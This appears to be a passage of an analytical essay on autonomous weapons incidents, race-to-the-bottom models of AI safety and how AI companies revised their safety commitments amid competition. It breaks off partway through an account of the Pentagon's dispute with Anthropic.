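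Some commentators linked a recent friendly-fire incident to AI before anyone had established its cause. On March 1, 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected the losses with the Patriot cases and with the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons. But The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a report, based on three people familiar with early findings, that a single Kuwaiti fighter jet had fired all three missiles. If that is right, the war's most expensive friendly-fire incident was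 probably a pilot's mistake. Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their raid on an American base had caused the confusion, according to Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*.

### The flash crash and its circuit breakers

The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 is the best-documented case of automated systems making each other's behaviour worse. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs it from records of individual trades in E-mini futures, contracts that track the American S&P 500 share index.

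At 2:32 pm a large investor began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If other traders doubled their activity, the program's target rate doubled too, even if they were panicking. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1 per cent and less than 1 per cent of the morning's buy orders remained. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

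Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. These traders are often blamed for the crash, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls their algorithms its primary drivers. Kirilenko and colleagues' account is more convincing because it draws on trade-by-trade data. For the flash-war argument, it means that fast machines can amplify a shock that began with a person's badly designed instruction.

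The analogy is weakest on recovery. Low prices gave buyers a reason to return, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The sinking of a ship and the deaths of its crew cannot be reversed.

Regulators needed several attempts to improve the safeguards. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the American markets regulator, explains that many individual shares were swinging wildly, but the fall was not broad enough to trigger the existing market-wide circuit breakers. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for single shares. Erroneous trades sometimes set these off, so in 2012 it approved a system that blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The market-wide breakers now halt trading after falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent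 in the S&P 500.

Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack such fail-safes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes military equivalents that would automatically restrict AI systems once fighting passed a set intensity. But war has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both sides. Enemies would also measure intensity differently and might lie about it, whereas everyone in a market sees the same price. A pause in fighting helps whichever side most needs to reload or hide, while a pause in trading favours nobody in particular. And militaries might have to learn from a war, whereas regulators could study every trade and try again two years later.

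### When a state loses a drone

Three aircraft losses allow a rough comparison of how governments respond when nobody is aboard.

| Aircraft lost | Deaths | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Drone over Turkey, October 2015 | None | Russia denied owning it and took no visible action |
| Russian jet near the Turkish-Syrian border, November 2015 | A pilot and a marine | Airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels, new air defences and a warship, military contacts cut |
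| American Global Hawk drone near Iran, June 2019 | None | Airstrikes planned and called off, sanctions |

Lin-Greenberg opens his wargame study with the two Turkish cases, which look like a natural experiment because they involved the same two countries a month apart, with a drone in one case and a crewed jet in the other. After the loss of the jet, Vladimir Putin spoke of "a stab in the back". According to Burrows (2015), in *Moscow reacts with fury*, Russia announced that fighters would escort its bombers over Syria and that it would send its long-range S-400 air-defence system there. Its foreign minister still said that Russia was not planning a war with Turkey.

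The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Russia said the drone wasn't its own and so could hardly retaliate for losing it. Quartz's *Turkish jets just shot down a suspected Russian drone* reported that the drone resembled a Russian Orlan-10 and had flown about 3 kilometres into Turkey. According to The Durango Herald's *Turkey shoots down drone*, an American official said it was Russian, Moscow denied this, and Turkey's foreign minister said his country had not yet determined the owner. But the denial was easier because nobody was aboard. The jet had two pilots, one of whom died, and a video showed both ejecting.

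Iran shot down a $130 million US Global Hawk surveillance drone on June 20, 2019. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it had stayed over international waters. President Trump suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had fired and said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", according to a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace. By his own account, he called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due to begin, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He said those deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone.

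His explanation closely matches what the officers in Lin-Greenberg's wargames said. Trump and his vice-president also both doubted that Iran's leaders had authorised the attack, which fits the idea that uncertainty about who ordered an attack can give leaders a reason not to retaliate. But Trump had campaigned on ending long wars, and he may have given whichever of his reasons sounded best.

The United States came close to retaliating. According to USIP, Houthi rebels in Yemen had shot down an American Reaper drone on June 6, and Iran had fired at another on June 13. The planned strikes would have followed three attacks on drones in two weeks, and would have killed people in response to attacks that had killed nobody. Iran also said it had spared an American patrol plane with 35 people aboard, which suggests that both governments thought attacking a crewed aircraft was more dangerous than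 attacking a drone.

The cases support the view that losing a machine is less provocative than losing a crew. Autonomy played no part in the difference, since none of the drones was selecting targets for an attack.

### Drones over NATO's borders

Russian drones and missiles now regularly enter the airspace of NATO countries near the war in Ukraine. *Russia Escalates Border Strikes as More Drones Enter NATO Airspace*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a rise in these crossings since 2022.

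Several incidents in November 2026 could have gone further than they did:

- NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).
- On November 20, two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland. PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) reported that Poland's prime minister considered it a probable provocation, timed to coincide with European military exercises there.
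- A few days later, Poland's military authorised its forces to shoot down a Russian drone but held fire when the drone turned east, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*.

The Polish government judged the incident deliberate, though a navigation fault or Ukrainian jamming might also have caused it. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about this attribution problem, but here it arose with missiles and drones that generally fly to coordinates chosen before launch.

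The drone that turned east shows why it can be useful for a human to decide late whether to fire. An automatic system authorized to fire at anything that crossed the border might have destroyed the drone before it turned. That would probably have done little harm, because no Russians were aboard and Poland had the right to defend its airspace. The same rule would be much riskier if a crewed aircraft strayed across the border. In December, Poland urged its allies to find ways of destroying Russian missiles and drones before they land, according to ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026). The case for automating part of this work grows stronger as defenders have to do it more often.

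### Autonomy in Ukraine and the Middle East

Most drones in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that both sides have tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, but that people control most of them remotely and the drones do not cooperate with each other. Some have software that guides them through the last few hundred metres, so they can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones are not autonomous in the sense that matters here, because a pilot chooses the target before the software takes over.

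In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets using AI. Engineers can examine a captured drone to find out whether its computer is capable of this, but they can't easily tell whether the drone selected its own target in a particular attack. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes Ukraine as the most visible example of a war with AI and autonomous weapons, but the example it develops is MetaConstellation, which is decision-support software. Made by the American company Palantir, it combines satellite images with secret intelligence. Ukraine used it to locate Russian troops during the liberation of Kherson in 2022.

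The same is true of the best-known systems in the Middle East. According to the Belfer Center, Israel has used programs called Lavender and Gospel to find targets from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that its analysts check each target independently. If the officers are right, the software could have increased the violence without selecting anything by itself, because it let a few analysts approve far more strikes than they could have prepared by hand. But Israel's leaders also chose to fight a much more intense war after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and nobody outside the army can say how many strikes would have happened without the software.

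The 2026 war with Iran is even harder to assess, because a strike looks the same from outside whether an analyst or a program first proposed the target. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which peaked just before the war, is evidence of what the department wanted to be free to do, but not of what it did in Iran. The effect of the drones is clearer. According to The War Zone, one of the Iranian drones that entered Kuwait hit a base and killed six Americans. Such losses make restraint difficult, whether a person or a program chose the target.

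### Two attacks near nuclear thresholds

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was the first between two nuclear powers in which both used drones heavily. India blamed Pakistan for a massacre of 26 people, nearly all tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and on May 7 it struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan shot down Indian fighter jets. Over the next few days both sides sent large numbers of drones across the border, and India's included Israeli-made Harops. On May 10 the two countries attacked each other's air bases with missiles and other weapons, then agreed to a ceasefire.

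The Harop can home in on a radar by itself or attack a target that an operator picks on a screen. India has not said which mode it used, so no autonomous attack has been confirmed. The drones may have given both governments an option between doing nothing and sending pilots again, which could have slowed the escalation. They may equally have prolonged the exchange until it reached the air bases. Either way, the massacre and the first airstrikes came before the drones, and the most dangerous step relied mainly on missiles.

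On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps half of those destroyed. The aircraft hit included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Under Russia's published doctrine, an attack on military sites could justify nuclear use if it would disrupt a nuclear response.

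This attack is the closest real example of how cheap conventional drones could threaten a nuclear arsenal. Russia responded with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, much like those it was already carrying out. Its restraint is reassuring, but this was a mild test because the attack did not touch Russia's submarines or mobile missiles. Bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of its nuclear forces to find and the least important for retaliation.

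Ukraine said that a separate operator controlled each drone over Russian mobile networks, and that AI could take over if the signal failed. Autonomy may have helped some drones reach their targets, but people had chosen the bases and aircraft months in advance. The attack would have been just as provocative if people had piloted every drone all the way.

### Few cases and many secrets

A peaceful record proves little when there have been few incidents. Suppose autonomous weapons had been involved in ten serious incidents between rival states and none had led to war. If each incident had carried a 26 per cent risk of war, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none (0.74¹⁰). Ten incidents without war therefore could not rule out a risk of one in four, and the real number of confirmed incidents is closer to zero.

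The known cases are also not a fair sample. Shootdowns that kill people lead to inquiries, while a false track that an operator rejects may only be recorded in a log. Autonomous weapons look less common than they are when governments hide attacks, and more common when manufacturers exaggerate what their drones can do. Software can also change between flights, so even a captured drone shows only what that one could do.

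No one can rerun the crises, either. If the Global Hawk had been a crewed aircraft, Trump might have gone ahead with the strikes. But the United States might also have kept a crewed aircraft further from Iran, in which case Iran would not have shot it down.

Governments could answer at least the factual questions. Fourteen months after the Tornado was lost, Britain published a six-page account that included the computer's criteria, the missing code and the one minute the crew had to decide. No state has published anything comparable about an attack in which a weapon chose its own target.

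## Why competition might weaken safety standards

Two companies may both want to test their AI models thoroughly and still release them half-tested, because each fears that the other will release first. Such a contest, in which each side lowers its standards because its rivals might lower theirs, is called a race to the bottom. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain how one could develop among AI companies. Much of their reasoning also fits states that are developing weapons. The argument has four premises:

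1. Safety costs time or performance. Testing takes staff and months, and a safer product may have to do less, like a self-driving car with a lower top speed.
2. Being first pays. An early company can lock in customers and hire scarce researchers, and an early military may gain an advantage in war.
3. Rivals cannot verify each other's care. They can see when a model comes out, but not which tests its developer skipped.
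4. Harm from an accident falls partly on others. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the car's owner, so the manufacturer may not bear the full cost.

A developer that cuts its testing gains speed and shifts part of the risk onto outsiders. Its rivals suspect this but cannot check, so they cut their own testing to keep up. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, but their products are more dangerous.

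### A payoff table

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep or cut a shared testing standard. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps the standard | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the standard | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the standard, A gets 4 by cutting it and 3 by keeping it. If B cuts it, A gets 1 by cutting it and 0 by keeping it. Cutting is better for A by 1 either way, and the same is true for B, so both cut the standard and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

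Now suppose that accidents also hurt a developer who cuts the standard, through recalls or lawsuits, so that cutting alone yields 2 instead of 4. A still prefers to cut if B cuts, but now prefers to keep the standard if B keeps it. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping it. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from keeping the standard and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from cutting it, so keeping is better when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

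Trust can be enough to solve a stag hunt. An inspection that raised A's estimate of *p* from 40 to 60 per cent would change A's decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection would not change A's decision, because A gains by cutting even if B is certain to keep the standard. Verification helps there only if violations are punished. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be greater than 2 to outweigh the gain of 1.

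Rivals can also punish each other if they expect to meet again. Suppose both keep the standard until one of them cuts it, after which both cut it permanently. Keeping the standard is worthwhile if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. If a violation takes one extra round to discover, the violator gets the payoff of 4 twice, and the chance of another round must be at least 58 per cent. Slow detection can therefore cause an agreement to fail when both rivals would otherwise have had reason to keep it.

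Askell and colleagues draw five factors from a general version of this table. Developers cooperate more readily when they trust each other more, gain more from joint safety, lose less if they keep the standard and a rival drops it, gain less by dropping the standard while a rival keeps it, and suffer more if everybody drops it. Small changes can matter. If customers rewarded careful developers, so that the payoff for being the only one to keep the standard rose from 0 to 0.5, cooperation in the stag hunt would require a *p* of only one third.

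### *Racing to the Precipice*

The payoff table treats safety as all or nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let developers choose how much of it to give up. Their model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
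3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

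Enmity matters because it determines how much risk a losing team will take to overtake the leader. Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader, with safety level *s*, is ahead by a margin *d*. The runner-up can win only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and winning would then be worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

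With μ set at 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

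In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and when everyone knows that two teams are almost level, the leader has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead. Races become safer when teams learn that the leader is comfortably ahead, but this doesn't offset the added danger in close races.

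Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The scoring rule assumes that safety slows a team down, so the model shows what follows if that premise is true but cannot be evidence for it.

### Luck and desperate laggards

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's odds of winning. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time when it is 10.

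Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In other races, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one, so the warning about information is much less general than it first appeared. They expect high decisiveness when a technology refines an existing one, as many new AI models do, but nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

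Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also create a race. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examine when states will deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. This depends largely on the state that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state will not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close behind, it will cut corners on safety for a chance of winning.

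Whether a state that is behind in the race does better by rushing depends on how bad losing would be and how likely rushing is to let it win. Suppose a disaster does the state 1 unit of harm, losing does it *e* units, and the state is sure to lose if it waits. If it rushes, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of losing anyway. The average harm from rushing is then 0.2 + 0.5*e*, which is less than *e* if *e* is above 0.4. If the state is so far behind that rushing gives it only a 5 per cent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, rushing is better than waiting only if *e* is above 0.8.

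A race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when it is close. When a hostile and capable laggard catches up, it no longer needs to gamble on safety, and the shared risk falls. Policies that aim to keep a rival behind, such as export controls on advanced chips, may therefore make the world safer if they leave the rival too weak to compete, but more dangerous if the rival can still compete and is desperate enough to gamble.

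*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns of "risk compensation", in which people take more risks because a technology has become safer. Suppose a state keeps an autonomous drone in storage because using it would carry a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If engineers halve that risk, the state may deploy the drone, raising the actual risk from zero to 10 per cent. Making the most dangerous versions of a technology safer is more clearly worthwhile when states are already using them.

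Rivals might also end a race by making a trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, so it needs no outside authority.

### When a shared danger favours restraint

The risk of an accident that would ruin everyone gives even selfish rivals a reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

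If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing cannot last, and the companies can hold AI development to the pace of safety research without a government telling them to. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research and more patient companies make restraint easier. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

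The result is encouraging, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that only the companies' own lost profits count, so a danger that fell mainly on outsiders would not restrain them. The second is that the companies know how large the risk is. In reality, developers disagree about it, and one that thinks the danger is small has reason to race even if its rival would prefer to stop.

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce a model of trust in *Racing to Ruin*. Each company wants to stop if its rival stops, but fears the rival may be a "crazy type" that never will. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, whereas two rational companies with a great deal of trust will very probably stop.

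Between these extremes, a modest improvement in monitoring might undermine an agreement to stop, even though a large improvement would support it. If companies can quickly find out whether a rival has stopped, each is tempted to carry on until it has proof, and the agreement fails. If they can find out even faster, a company can risk stopping first because its rival will soon see this and follow.

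### Experiments and games with people

These models assume that developers calculate their best moves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do. Participants were paired online, each playing a company in a race to develop a technology, and the researchers analysed the choices of 338 people. The rules resemble those of earlier models such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe developers pay an extra cost and progress more slowly.

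In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, each additional round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared them.

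However, a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 per cent maximum would have a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In the researchers' model of the game, the best strategy at 90 per cent is to start Safe and then copy the rival, but participants often chose Unsafe.

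The clearest pattern in the researchers' exploratory analysis was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. When the players were level and a participant had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those in front more likely to choose Unsafe again.

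The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group developing the same technology without a rival. Accidents hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the 10 per cent version, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 units each, against 59 if both always chose Safe, so cutting safety was not a mistake. The results do support the idea that people copy a rival's carelessness, which is one step in a race to the bottom.

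Simulation games allow more realistic choices than short experiments but provide less rigorous evidence. In Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, participants explore possible futures with advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a structured exercise in which an expert in gathering judgements asked the game's three senior facilitators what they had learned from running it. Facilitators may notice patterns that a short experiment would miss, but the findings rest on three people's impressions. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may affect how participants play.

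### How well the premises hold

Safety does not always slow a developer down. A model that ignores instructions is a poor product, and the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 performed badly as well as being dangerous. Developers have their own reasons to fix such faults. Safety is more likely to slow them down when it involves precautions against rare disasters or misuse by others, because a developer could spend money on these for years without seeing any benefit.

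Entering a market later can have advantages. Askell and colleagues point out that later companies can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. They cite research arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first, and say their own analysis focuses on the more pessimistic cases. AI development may also have no end point, in which case rivals will keep competing and can reward or punish each other's behaviour.

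Customers, courts and insurers can make careless companies lose money. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from releasing products early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made them bear more of the cost of their failures. But customers can punish an unsafe AI company only if they can tell that its model is unsafe, and even the developer may not know.

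Liability also works poorly for the largest accidents. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers may be unable to cover such a loss.

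Verification may be the hardest problem to solve. Companies can let outsiders examine their systems, or pay people who find faults. Two American industry schemes suggest that inspections work better when someone can enforce the results, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally rate the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power plants, above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

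### How states differ from companies

States have no regulator above them, so nobody can reliably fine a great power for skipping tests the way a government can fine a company. Weapons are also harder to inspect than companies' products, because militaries keep them secret. Askell and colleagues note that some governments have cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason not to accept strict rules.

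States may also have more to lose than companies by coming second. A company that falls behind loses sales, and its owners may sell it to a competitor. A government may fear military defeat, which corresponds to a high level of enmity in the race models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the resulting argument that the strongest state can deter its enemies, so slowing down for safety checks leaves a country vulnerable.

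Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level abilities. They accept that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that these supporters overestimate the benefits of racing and overlook how it encourages the other side to race. If this argument is right, a government that cuts its standards should not expect the payoff of 4 to last, because its rival will soon cut standards too.

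Other differences make agreement easier between states than between companies. Only a few states can compete at the highest level, whereas a 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the projects were probably never serious contenders, but a single careless project could cause a disaster. Companies that want to agree on standards must also avoid breaking competition law, which does not bind governments negotiating a treaty.

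Governments cannot escape the consequences of an accident by going bankrupt. A badly tested weapon may kill a country's own soldiers or start a war that its leaders did not want, so the payoff from being the only state to cut standards may be closer to 2 than to 4. In that case states face a stag hunt, and hotlines, shared test results or inspections could help them maintain standards even without penalties. The temptation to cut standards would be much stronger for a weapon whose failures would mainly harm foreign civilians.

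Competition between companies and competition between countries also affect each other. A government could solve its companies' prisoner's dilemma by imposing the same rules on all of them, but companies can move abroad, and rivals in other countries may face no such rules. If the government believes its security depends on those companies staying ahead, it has a reason to leave their standards weak even when the companies ask for stronger ones.

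## What AI companies have done under competition

AI companies date and usually explain revisions to their safety standards, so outsiders can compare a promise with its replacement and see whether the company cited its rivals as the reason. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each dropped a promise or added an exception to one. Later in 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and Anthropic postponed its next model, although neither faced less competition than before.

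### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. In a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons or surveillance, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google removed the section in February 2025, as Love, Solon and Alba reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025). The new principles instead promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

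Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, published a blog post alongside the change. Fortune (2025) reported that they described a "global competition" for "AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. They also said that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. They cited competition, mainly between countries, but did not mention the promises that Google had dropped or say that competition was the reason for dropping them.

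Government demand is an equally good explanation for Google dropping its pledge. Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, and the Pentagon was buying more AI. Google's rivals had also moved first, with OpenAI removing a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024 and Meta opening its models to the American military that November. A company that drops a pledge in order to win defence contracts is both competing with other suppliers and pleasing a government.

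### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's safety framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would do four things first:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
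- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival released a comparable model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3. Two companies with this clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each has to stay above the other, but both could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may add little to the danger.

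Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risks. Anthropic had included a similar exception in its own policy the previous October. The clause shows only that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its rules, not that it has lowered a safeguard. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should find out if it makes one.

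Changes in practice are harder to see than changes in written policy. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones, and that people familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly. If they were right, competition weakened testing without any change to the written framework.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

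Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised in it to pause training if the required safeguards were not ready. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the British research organisation GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within nine months.

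On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its previous policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not. The new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Of the three companies, Anthropic was the most explicit in giving competition as its reason.

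The company also had other reasons. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned from more than two years of using its "voluntary framework" and wanted to fix the framework's shortcomings. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had been pushing for it for about a year and thought the earlier strategy of making specific commitments had been a mistake. Since his push began so much earlier, it is unlikely that the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in the week of the revision caused the change.

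Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added requirements for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. GovAI thought these would make the company more transparent, although they still rely largely on its own reporting. GovAI also preferred honesty about constraints to promises that the company would not keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, was more critical and examined whether Anthropic had broken its promises.

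The revision is what one would expect if competition were weakening safety commitments. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, which could make a company lose its lead, and added a risk report, which takes some staff time. According to Time, it still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic kept the policy's appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", in version 3.4 in July.

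GovAI feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without making up for it. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment similarly chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had. Safety frameworks had also spread through the industry because companies copied one another.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon for classified work but wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the most capable AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, so his objection was about safety standards as much as ethics.

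The dispute came to a head in late February 2026:

1. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused.
2. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.
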